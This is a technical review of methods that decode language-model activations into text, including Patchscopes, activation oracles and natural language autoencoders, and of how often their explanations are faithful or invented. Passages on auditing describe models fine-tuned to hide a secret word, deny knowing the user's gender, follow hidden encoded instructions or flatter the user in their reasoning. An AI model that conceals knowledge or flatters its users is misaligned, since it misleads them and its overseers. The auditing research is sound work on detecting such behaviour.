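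| Attribute | Patchscope, inspected model trained | Patchscope, inspected model untrained | LIT, inspected model trained | LIT, inspected model untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country | 18% | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| food | 35% | 38% | 25% | 45% |
| drink | 33% | 34% | 33% | 28% |
| music | 47% | 42% | 23% | 23% |
| sport | 34% | 35% | 15% | 26% |
| board game | 43% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| average | 35% | 37% | 24% | 27% |

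A reader that always answers will sometimes guess correctly, even in the untrained columns, where the vectors can't contain the facts. Its scores there should be compared with chance, not with the zero that Li and colleagues argue a faithful reader would score. If ten answers are equally common, a random pick is right 10 per cent of the time. Under the any-layer rule, three independent picks would include a right answer 27 per cent of the time, and seven picks 52 per cent. The Patchscope's 32 target layers could easily amount to that many independent picks, so guessing can account for practically all of its scores.

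LIT, which the any-layer rule doesn't affect, scored 12 per cent on countries, about what guessing would produce. The other scores range from 23 to 45 per cent. If the answers were equally common, these scores would be too high to come from guessing, since chance variation with 40 people is only about 5 percentage points either way. But if two in five people liked the same food, a reading model that always named that food would score 40 per cent.

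Alternatively, LIT may have recognised some names and recalled their biographies. Li and colleagues describe the names in the untrained condition as ones the reading model knew. But if LIT were recalling biographies, sport should have been its strongest attribute, because before its LIT training the reading model could recall 97 per cent of the sports it had learned when asked in words. LIT scored 26 per cent on sport, so uneven answers look like the better explanation.

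These figures show that the reading model supplied the content of its answers, because an ordinary Llama can't have put an invented sport into a vector. Training the inspected model made no visible difference, and the averages were slightly higher without that training. The figures don't show that the reading model reported correct facts about particular people.

The scores in the trained columns are the same when the inspected model lacks the relevant knowledge, so they are no evidence that anything it knew reached the reading model. This undermines another of the paper's conclusions, since Li and colleagues take those scores as a sign that a reading model can describe these people once it has learned about the same world. A linear probe trained on the inspected model's vectors averaged 25 per cent, but with so few possible answers, it too may have scored partly by predicting common ones.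 The country results are the least informative, because the inspected model itself could recall only 20 per cent of the countries.

A test modelled on the Diana example gives clearer evidence of what the reading model adds. The source prompt was only a name from the shuffled dataset, and the vector was patched into the same layer of the reading model, with one attempt per layer. An ordinary Llama used as the reading model got 2 or 3 per cent of the attributes right, whether or not the inspected model had learned them. When both models had learned them, accuracy was 31 per cent with vectors from layer 1 and peaked at 35 per cent at layer 5. The reading model must have supplied most of the biography, because a single layer is hardly enough for the inspected model to have retrieved it.

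In one experiment, the decoded text did reflect the inspected model's knowledge. The source prompt listed a person's shuffled attributes and ended in "Their name is". The reading model had learned the original facts, so it couldn't work out the name from the description. With vectors from the inspected model's top layers, it still got part of the name right in up to 14 per cent of cases, though never the whole name. When the inspected model hadn't learned the shuffled facts either, the reading model got no part of the name right. Li and colleagues point out that the inspected model was about to output the first name anyway, and that the logit lens may be a better tool for such cases. The decoded text therefore showed the inspected model's next word, not a store of biographical facts.

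The researchers list several limits. They mainly used question-answering tasks and models with about 8 billion parameters, and they trained their text reconstructors on vectors from only two layers. They leave open whether larger models would give more faithful descriptions, but still consider the methods promising.

### Secrets absent from the source prompt

Karvonen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with activation oracles. They made their own version of the shuffled dataset, with 100 people and 500 texts about each, and fine-tuned four models on it. The oracles had been trained only on vectors from the original models. On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for an untrained reader to about 14 per cent with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35 per cent, although the choice of training data made no clear difference.

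Text inversion could produce a correct answer here only by luck. Suppose that in the shuffled data, Ahmed Hassan comes from Italy. Even if the oracle reconstructed the source prompt perfectly, it would recover only "My name is Ahmed Hassan", and its own associations would suggest Egypt. Of the information available to the oracle, only the vectors could indicate Italy.

The 14 per cent score is low enough that it could come from lucky guesses. Karvonen and colleagues say that each answer often applied to only three to five of the 100 people. If that held for every attribute, always giving the same answer would score 3 to 5 per cent. But many more people could share a popular sport such as football, and a trained reader may be better than an untrained one at producing short, common answers. Running the oracle on the original model's vectors for the same names would show how much of the 14 per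 cent comes from guessing.

The facts may also have been hard to find in the vectors. The fine-tuned models got over 80 per cent right on open questions about these people, but only about 55 per cent on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50. In the Llama and Qwen experiments, the oracle did better than the fine-tuned model on the yes-or-no questions.

Stronger evidence comes from a game called Taboo, played by 20 fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. Each gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it, and the word doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data. The source prompt is a demand for the word that contains no clue to it, and the model refuses. The oracle named the right word from the vectors of this exchange in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

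Guessing could not produce that figure, because the same oracle reads all 20 models and an answer that didn't depend on the vectors could be right for only one secret word, or 5 per cent of cases. Reconstructing the source prompt from the vectors would not reveal the word either. The oracle started as an ordinary Gemma and never learned which model had which word, so the information must have come from the vectors.

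Other models in the same suite had learned to treat the user as a man or a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender in 97 per cent of cases, again from a source prompt that didn't mention it.

A third group of models received a hidden instruction, which the oracle recovered 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. This result is much weaker evidence about the inspected model's knowledge, because the instruction was in the source prompt, written in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. A reading model that reconstructed the encoded text could in principle decode it, although Karvonen and colleagues say that none of the three kinds of secret can be recovered from the prompt alone.

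The researchers also gave the oracle differences between vectors. They asked an original model and a fine-tuned version for the same joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted one set of vectors from the other. Fine-tuning had taught the models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An auditing program that read the oracle's descriptions could typically name the subject of the advice, although in some runs it could also question the models directly. Reconstructing the request would not have revealed that subject, because the request only asked for the joke.

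These results may differ from those of Li and colleagues largely because of what the inspected model was doing. A model playing Taboo needs its secret word to produce almost every reply, if only to avoid saying it, whereas a model reading "My name is Ahmed Hassan" doesn't need to retrieve his favourite drink. The successes with secrets therefore don't imply that an oracle can retrieve every fact the inspected model has learned.

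### Released oracles on unfamiliar tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 on problems unlike their training data. The answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when asked for more detail, the oracles gave made-up details in confident language. On the three tasks where reconstructing nearby text doesn't help, the oracles did no better than chance or barely better.

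In the first task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the inspected model had produced any of it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In the second, it had to distinguish honest reasoning from written reasoning in which the inspected model had changed its answer to please the user but never mentioned the user. It couldn't do this reliably. In the third, a logic puzzle lacked a necessary piece of information, and the oracle couldn't identify what was confusing the inspected model.

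The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to abandon it. The oracles' correct explanations mostly repeated keywords from near the position where the vectors were taken, which is what text inversion would produce.

The paper also describes a case involving real knowledge of the confound that Li and colleagues found with invented people. It used oracles on Chinese models to ask about censored topics. An oracle that starts as a copy of the inspected model shares its knowledge of those topics, so it can describe the withheld facts without reading them from the vectors. The paper concludes that the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge. It found some signal in tasks closer to the training data, such as predicting neighbouring tokens, choosing among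 plausible reasons for turning back, and detecting a slight change to the model's vectors before the change showed in its text.

One of the negative results probably understates what activation oracles can detect. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to all kinds of yes-or-no questions. The original oracle was only 50 per cent accurate, no better than chance, at detecting answers meant to please the user. But its AUROC, based on the scores for "Yes" and "No", was 0.83, which shows that it had picked up much of the relevant information even though almost none of it appeared in its answers.

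### What better training changed

Bauer and colleagues suspected that training on the LatentQA conversations encourages the oracle to be vague and invent things, because the answers require details of a system prompt that may be impossible to recover from the vectors. They replaced these conversations with questions about the inspected model's own reasoning. Another language model split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its vectors. The oracle therefore gains less from text inversion during training.

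They also gave the oracle vectors from five neighbouring layers instead of one, used a stronger version of each vector, and trained the oracle to predict tokens in text that the inspected model had written. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of tests for oracles. One test presents vectors from identical tokens that followed different text and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. Others include Taboo and predicting the numbers in an equation. AObench also has a task called PersonaQA, but its questions are about the system prompt, not invented people.

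On a scale where chance is zero, the average AObench score rose from 0.244 with the original recipe to 0.435 with all the changes. The new conversations had the largest effect, raising the score to 0.310 on their own. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Invented details at first became more common, probably because false claims are easier to detect when they are specific. The score for avoiding them then improved from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say that the oracles still frequently invent details.

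Repeated sampling can filter out many of the inventions. On Taboo, an oracle that read a single vector named the right word 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, 19.4 per cent of the cases were left, and 94.3 per cent of those answers were right. Agreement wouldn't filter out errors caused by a strong association in the reading model. An oracle that associates Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan might well give Pakistan as his country of origin in all ten answers.

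How much the vectors add beyond the text is still unclear. When asked why a model was about to turn back, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one vector and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 vectors, it matched an ordinary Qwen3 8B that had read the full text, and with 50 it did better, but the ordinary Qwen had not been trained for the task. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same questions with the preceding text in place of the vectors, and it performed about as well as the oracle.

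They don't consider this last result reliable enough to be strong evidence. They write that if it held on every task, an oracle would be no better than a text reader for monitoring a model. An oracle could still show whether a particular vector contains a piece of information, and could help audit a model whose weights differ from the oracle's own.

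## Can the text miss or contradict what the representation holds?

A reading model can omit or contradict information that the vector contains. A failed decoding therefore shows only that one reading model, with one target prompt and one pair of layers, didn't produce the information, which may still be in the vector. The best-known example is the purple broccoli mentioned earlier, which the reading model called green. That experiment makes false negatives plausible, but it doesn't show that the vectors contained the unusual colour.

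### Facts that a reader fails to use

Language models can ignore a fact even when the prompt states it in words. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a document saying that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two", as its older training data suggested. They also tested LLaMA 30B on questions paired with documents in which a random name replaced the correct answer. The model gave the substituted name only 9.6 per cent of the time.

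Later models follow the prompt more often. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions that each got wrong without a supporting passage. When given a passage containing the right answer, Llama 3 8B gave that answer 59.5 per cent of the time, and the other three did so between 86 and 91 per cent of the time. A patched vector is a less familiar input than a sentence, so a reading model will probably miss more of what the vector contains.

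Simpler readers miss things for a different reason. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace the computation that leads from a subject's vector $s$ to an answer with one linear map per relation,

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b.$$

They estimated $W$ and $b$ from GPT-J's own derivatives on eight examples and tested only facts that GPT-J got right. For almost half of the 47 relations, the map gave the same answer as GPT-J more than 60 per cent of the time. It did poorly on company CEOs and on what tools are used for, where the linear probe also failed in the GPT-J comparison described earlier. Someone who relied on the map might conclude that the vectors lacked this information, although GPT-J could answer from them.

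### The purple broccoli

Gong and colleagues paired each of 1,146 nouns for everyday objects with the two colours that most often appear alongside it in RedPajama, a text collection modelled on Llama's training data. They then asked each model in words to choose between the two colours for each noun, offering them in both orders. If the model chose the more frequent colour both times, they counted the noun as biased for that model. The number of biased nouns ranged from 166 for Llama 2 7B to 516 for Qwen3 4B.

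The source prompt always states the less frequent colour, as in "Here is a purple broccoli". The researchers patch the noun's vector into "The color of x is green or purple?" and record how often the reading model answers with the stated colour. In all four models, this show rate was lower for biased nouns than for the others, by 11.84 to 28.47 per cent (18.84 per cent on average).

The show rate would fall whether the reading model's associations override the colour in the vector, as Gong and colleagues conclude, or the vector holds no colour at all. A reading model that received only "broccoli" would answer "green", because the researchers chose the biased nouns for that response. For the other nouns, it would have no consistent preference and would sometimes give the stated colour by chance. The comparison therefore shows that associations affect the answers, but not that they suppress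 a stored colour.

The show rate is also hard to interpret because the researchers average over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50 per cent. In a similar task about whether people in different occupations are young or old, the plain Patchscope scored 50.00 per cent with both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Those two scores may reflect a preference for one position in the list rather than anything in the vectors.

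### Did the vectors contain the colour?

In the source prompt, "purple" comes before "broccoli", so attention can carry the colour into the vector for "broccoli". But the model doesn't have to put it there, since later positions can attend to "purple" directly.

Gong and colleagues also use two measurements to choose which layer to patch. For one, they add a question such as "What color is broccoli?" to the source prompt and use the logit lens to compare the scores of the two colours at each layer. The question comes after the noun, so it can't change the noun's vector. If the question makes the colour easier to read, it does so in a vector at a later position, which they don't patch in the main experiment.

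The other measurement uses a linear probe trained to classify nouns by colour. Gong and colleagues take a direction from the probe and compare it with the direction in which a small change to the patched vector would most increase the probability of the right answer. A close match suggests that the reading model would respond to colour information in the vector, but it doesn't show that the vector from "purple broccoli" contains any. Running the probe on that vector would be more informative, but they don't report how often the probe gives the stated colour.

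For some of the gender questions, the vector can't contain the answer. The occupation template is "This is an exceptional", followed by the occupation and then "man" or "woman". In a model that reads from left to right, the occupation's vector cannot depend on the word after it. When the reading model falls back on a stereotype, it hasn't missed any gender information in the vector, but its answer is still counted as unfaithful in the show rate. This affects 19 of the 106 gender items before filtering. The other three templates put the gender first.

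The most useful missing control is a vector from "Here is a broccoli" or "Here is a green broccoli". If the reading model chose "purple" more often with the vector from "purple broccoli" than with the control vector, the difference would have to come from the vector.

### Subtracting the reading model's associations

To correct the answers, Gong and colleagues propose BALOR, short for Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. BALOR runs two prompts in parallel. The target prompt $T$ contains the patched vector, while the contrastive prompt $T^*$ has the noun in words: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" With $l$ for the logits and $\sigma$ for the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, the corrected distribution is

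$$p = \sigma\left[(1+\alpha)\,l(T) - \alpha\,l(T^*)\right].$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. At $\alpha = 0$, the method is an ordinary Patchscope.

Suppose the patched prompt gives "green" a logit of 4 and "purple" a logit of 3. If these are the only options, "purple" has a probability of 27 per cent. The contrastive prompt gives "green" a logit of 5 and "purple" a logit of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected logits are $2 \times 4 - 5 = 3$ for "green" and $2 \times 3 - 1 = 5$ for "purple", which raises the probability of "purple" to 88 per cent.

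The correction repeats at every generated token. In the version Gong and colleagues recommend, both prompts continue with the same corrected token. Otherwise the two texts would become different, and the difference between their logits would no longer come from the vector alone.

The table shows how often each model gave the stated colour for biased nouns. In the open version, the prompt gives examples of other objects with their less frequent colours and ends with "the color of x is", without naming any colour options for x.

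| Model | Two options, Patchscope | Two options, BALOR | Open, Patchscope | Open, BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.05% | 49.39% | 5.42% | 52.10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.10% | 71.66% | 14.24% | 69.77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.40% | 56.42% | 10.97% | 47.62% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.20% | 73.45% | 18.41% | 68.90% |

Prompting the reading model to ignore outside knowledge helped much less. The best of three such instructions raised Llama 3 8B's score with two options from 23.40 to 32.40 per cent.

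### What else could turn green into purple

Subtracting the associations can produce "purple" even if the vector holds no colour. In the table below, where all the logits are invented, the contrastive prompt again gives "green" a logit of 5 and "purple" a logit of 1, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| What the vector holds | Green, purple before | Green, purple after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| broccoli and purple | 4, 3 | 3, 5 | purple |
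| broccoli, read as easily as the word | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | green |
| broccoli, read poorly | 2, 1 | −1, 1 | purple |

In the last row, the reading model only partly recognises the broccoli, so its preference for "green" is weaker than when it is given the word. BALOR treats this weaker preference as evidence for "purple". The first and last rows have the same difference between the two logits, so no choice of $\alpha$ can distinguish them.

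More generally, let $g$ be the amount by which the patched prompt favours "green" over "purple", and $g^*$ the same amount for the contrastive prompt. BALOR answers "purple" whenever

$$g < \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,g^*.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the answer changes from "green" to "purple" if patching reduces the preference for "green" to less than half its original size. With $\alpha = 4$, the highest value Gong and colleagues tested, a reduction of just over a fifth is enough. They report that the recommended version beat the plain Patchscope at all tested values from 0.4 to 4. But "purple" is always the right answer in their test, so any bias against "green" raises the score, which makes this result less reassuring.

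Patching probably weakens the preference. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers patch at layer 21 of 32, so the model has already processed the words after the placeholder ("is green or purple?") alongside an "x" for most of its layers. In the contrastive prompt, those words follow "broccoli" from the start.

The formula comes from context-aware decoding, a method in which Shi and colleagues compared a model's logits with and without a document in the prompt. It favours tokens that become more likely when the document is present. They point out that a document irrelevant to the answer leaves the output unchanged, since the two sets of logits are then equal. BALOR lacks this safeguard because its two prompts differ in more than the colour, with a patched placeholder in one and an ordinary word in the other.

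The open results are better evidence that the vectors hold the stated colour. Weakening "green" would not by itself make a model answer "purple" rather than any other colour, yet Llama 3.2 1B gave the stated colour for almost 70 per cent of the biased nouns. Some of these answers could still match by chance, for example if white is the second most frequent colour for many objects. Running the same test with a vector from the noun without a colour would show how often that happens.

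### When both colours are stored

The vector for "broccoli" at layer 21 may hold both that broccoli is usually green and that this one is purple. If the model adds known attributes to the vectors of objects, as it does for people and countries, the vector probably includes some trace of "green".

"The color of x is green or purple?" could be about broccoli in general or about the broccoli in the source prompt, so "green" may accurately describe something in the vector. If so, BALOR removes the general fact and leaves the particular one, which is useful for finding information from the source prompt but misleading as a description of everything the vector stores. Asking separately about broccoli's usual colour and this object's colour might reveal both facts, though the reading model can answer the general question from its own weights.

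The same problem arises if the source prompt says "green broccoli". The vector and the reading model's associations then agree, so a correction that assumes they conflict can only do harm. Jiang and colleagues measured this harm for context-aware decoding on text, using questions a model could already answer and passages that confirmed the answer. With $\alpha = 1$, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 64.75 to 21.25 per cent.

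Much of that drop occurs because the scoring requires an exact match. Llama often kept copying the passage after giving the right answer, while Qwen 2.5 7B tended to stop too early, writing "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming". These errors matter little when the reading model only has to choose between two colours, but they could spoil a longer description.

Jiang and colleagues suggest adjusting the correction at every token. Their method moves further towards the passage if the model is more confident with it than without it, and back towards the model's own knowledge otherwise. When the passage was wrong and the model's own answer was right, this raised Llama 3 8B's score from 4.5 to 33.25 per cent. Confidence would be a risky guide for a Patchscope, however, because a vector can hold an unusual fact, but only weakly.

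### Vectors from late layers

A reading model can also fail because of which layer of the inspected model the vector comes from. In the GPT-J comparison, Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that the Patchscope's accuracy declined for vectors from later layers. They suggest that these vectors have shifted towards predicting the next token. If "was" follows "The United States" in the source prompt, for example, the late vector at "States" mainly has to predict "was". The vector may still contain the name of the largest city, but the reading model can no longer extract it easily.

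This is plausible because each layer adds its output to the existing vector. An attribute doesn't disappear just because the model has stopped using it, although later additions can cancel it or make it relatively faint. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also cite a result from Hernandez and colleagues that fits the explanation. The linear map stayed accurate in late layers only when the next token was the attribute itself.

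The probe provides some direct evidence of false negatives. Almost all the cases where it beat the Patchscope were in later layers. For those tasks, a linear classifier could still predict the attribute from the late vectors, even though the Patchscope often failed to produce it. For attributes that the probe couldn't predict either, such as most CEOs, the decline doesn't show whether the information was lost or only harder to read. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest converting late vectors with a more flexible mapping $f$ before patching, but leave this to future work.

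### Mismatched layers and the leftover placeholder

Decoding can also fail because the target layer may receive a vector unlike its usual input. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched vectors from a smaller model into a larger one, next-token predictions were generally more accurate when the source and target layers were at corresponding depths, even though they had fitted a separate conversion for each pair of layers. Failure at one pair is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. Trying every target layer reduces such failures but also gives the reading model more chances to guess.

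Matching the layers doesn't remove the leftover "x" below the patch, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest is why entity descriptions got worse after about layer 5. In another of their examples, Vicuna 13B described Dwayne Johnson correctly with vectors from layers 3 to 6, but at layer 8 it described a "variable representing any number of things or concepts". For James Bond at layer 10, it described a variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series. The name had clearly reached the reading model, which combined it with the leftover "x".

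The interference varies between names and models. Vicuna 13B still described Queen Victoria correctly at layer 10, and none of the Pythia 12B examples show any interference. Ghandeharioun and colleagues propose testing other placeholders and patching several layers at once. Inserting every vector at the bottom of the reading model would also remove most of the leftover "x", but it would increase the mismatch for vectors from middle layers.

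## Does rebuilding the representation from the text prove the text true?

If a second model can rebuild a hidden representation from a text about it, the text must contain information that helps identify the representation. The text can still contain false claims, and many of the specific claims are false in the systems researchers have tested so far.

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) is the method that relies on this check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two language models together. The verbalizer turns a vector into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. The closer the reconstructed vector is to the original, the better the score. Unlike training an activation oracle, this needs no questions with known answers.

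### From a vector to text and back

Both models start as copies of the inspected model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers take a vector $h$ from a middle-to-late layer of the inspected model, scale it, and replace the placeholder's embedding with it before the verbalizer's first layer. The verbalizer then writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short passages.

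All of the verbalizer's layers therefore run after the patch, and they run again for every token of the explanation. This gives it even more opportunity to add content than in the Diana example at layer 6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer and describe things that aren't in the vector.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied $h$. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a fitted affine map converts its vector at the last token into the reconstruction $R(z)$. It has no access to $h$ or to the source prompt. The loss for the pair is the average squared error,

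$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \mid h}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right].$$

The researchers scale every $h$ to length 1. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, so the error depends only on their directions.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

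where $\bar{h}$ is the average vector. A reconstructor that always returned $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If vectors lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean, for example, a loss of 0.15 gives an FVE of 0.7.

### Where the readable English comes from

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be readable, let alone true. An untrained copy of the inspected model writes nonsense, because it has never received a vector from a higher layer as a token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about there. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's summary from the vector, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vector from the summary. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

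The two models then train together. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several explanations for each vector, and reinforcement learning makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. After this stage, the NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes a second training term, a KL penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-started version. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

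So the fluent English and the tendency to describe what a model is thinking about come from summaries written by another model, which was given the text but not the vector.

### A perfect score with every name wrong

In the earlier example with eight names, the loss is zero if the verbalizer writes the right name for every vector and the reconstructor rebuilds each vector perfectly. If the verbalizer instead writes "Oslo" for the Paris vector, "Lima" for the Oslo vector and so on through the list, and the reconstructor undoes the substitution, the loss is still zero even though every text is false.

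The reconstruction loss stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling $\sigma$ of the possible texts if the verbalizer writes $\sigma(z)$ in place of $z$ and the reconstructor computes $R(\sigma^{-1}(t))$ for each text $t$ it receives. The warm start and the KL penalty make such a wholesale substitution unlikely, but only because they keep the text similar to Claude's summaries.

A good score rules out text unrelated to the vector. The reconstructor sees only the explanation, so by the data processing inequality its output can't contain more information about $h$ than the explanation does. A verbalizer that wrote the same fluent paragraph for every vector could not get an FVE above zero. In terms of the three senses of "stored", the score measures how well the text identifies the vector.

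The verbalizer could also score well by copying the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find verbatim quotations in some explanations. They argue that complete copying is impossible because explanations are under 500 tokens and the vectors come from longer contexts.

### What a wrong detail costs

A false claim can survive training because the detail it gets wrong makes up only a small part of the vector. Suppose a text about Korean court history mentions a particular king, and its vector has length 1 and three perpendicular parts, with lengths 0.95 for the topic, 0.30 for the genre and 0.087 for the king. Suppose also that the reconstructor turns each claim into the corresponding part, gives a wrong claim its own perpendicular direction, and rescales the result to length 1.

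| Explanation | Squared error |
|---|---|
| everything right | 0 |
| topic and genre right, no king named | 0.0075 |
| topic and genre right, wrong king | 0.015 |
| genre and king right, wrong topic | 1.805 |

Replacing one wrong king's name with another leaves the error at 0.015. Correcting the name lowers the error by 0.015, less than a hundredth of what a wrong topic adds.

In this example, naming no king would still be slightly better than naming the wrong one, so training should discourage the invention a little. But the reconstructor is also being trained. If the verbalizer usually gets the king wrong, the reconstructor learns through regression to respond only weakly to the name, so the mistake adds even less to the reconstruction error.

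*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives an example from a small transformer trained on synthetic stories. In the story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. Dingeto took the vector before the text reached the juggling and the bead, so it could not contain either. The verbalizer described Mia at a market with a mirror, later painting and finding a shell. This explanation scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is the score for mismatched vectors and 1 is perfect.

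Dingeto then changed one claim at a time and measured how far the score fell,

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c}),$$

where $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with only claim $c$ altered.

| Claim | True? | Fall in score when altered |
|---|---|---|
| her name is Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| she is at the market | no | 0.10 |
| she carries a mirror | no | 0.11 |
| she paints | no | 0.14 |
| she finds a shell | no | 0.00 |

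Altering the false claim about the shell did not change the score, and altering the true name changed it little, if at all. The claims that affected the score most were all false. The verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently come to use words such as "market" as private codes, much like the substituted names above. A large fall in the score shows that the reconstructor relies on a claim, but the claim may still be false.

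### Which claims tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text to study confabulation, their term for false claims in its explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source. About 64 per cent of claims about themes were true, compared with about 28 per cent for named entities and about 24 per cent for other specific details.

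Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named the annals of the Joseon dynasty as a source, although the passage didn't include that title. This is what one would expect if the vector mainly conveys a topic and the verbalizer fills in the details from its own associations.

The researchers also deleted claims one by one. On average, deleting true claims increased reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims.

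Claims that the NLA repeated at several of the last ten tokens of a text were also more likely to be true. Repetition doesn't guarantee truth, because neighbouring vectors share most of their context and could trigger the same wrong association. For example, an NLA that confuses two dynasties at one token may well confuse them at all ten.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training, even as the FVE rose. All these figures concern claims about the source text, which anyone can check by reading it. They don't measure the error rate for claims about what the model plans or suspects.

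Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor depends little on exact wording. But this test could miss a code like Mia's market, since a French translation would still place her at a market.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

In an experiment from the same paper, editing an explanation changed what the inspected model wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit several times. The explanation also quoted a sentence about wearing a white jacket, which *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's own summary of the work, gives as an example of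 a hallucination.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran the original and the edited version through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction $\Delta$. They then added this direction to the model's vector at the line break:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

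At a steering strength $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the steering succeeded roughly half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result shows that the vector at the line break can influence the rhyme, and that the reconstructor turns the edited words into a direction the model responds to. This supports the idea that the model was already planning to write "rabbit", but a strong push towards "mouse" might have displaced "rabbit" even if the model normally chose its rhyme later. Replacing the whole vector with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, making the same replacement at the layer where earlier work had located the planning consistently produced "mouse".

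The steering also doesn't test the rest of the explanation. The white jacket was in both versions, so its contribution should largely cancel out in the subtraction. The experiment would probably have worked about as well if every unedited claim had been false.

The researchers recognised that their edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse", and a second experiment avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. Steering with an explanation in which "penalty" replaced "reward" made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit named no particular answer, so it must have worked through something like the model's representation of the incentive. But the behaviour is fragile and doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

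### Identifying and explaining

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can pick out a vector without correctly explaining what the vector does. They imagine an explanation with two clauses. The first describes a state that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

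The first clause identifies the state, and it may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the vector. The second, which they call characterizing, describes the state's role in the computation. If deleting this second clause leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score provides no support for it. If the clause does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score by moving the vector in the right direction, and a false account of the state's purpose could raise the score just as much by moving the vector the same way.

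As Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion results, true claims matter more to the reconstruction because true statements about a text tend to point to the region where its vector lies, and related false claims point somewhere nearby. They also note that the researchers deleted only claims about the source text, so nobody has tested the characterizing clauses this way.

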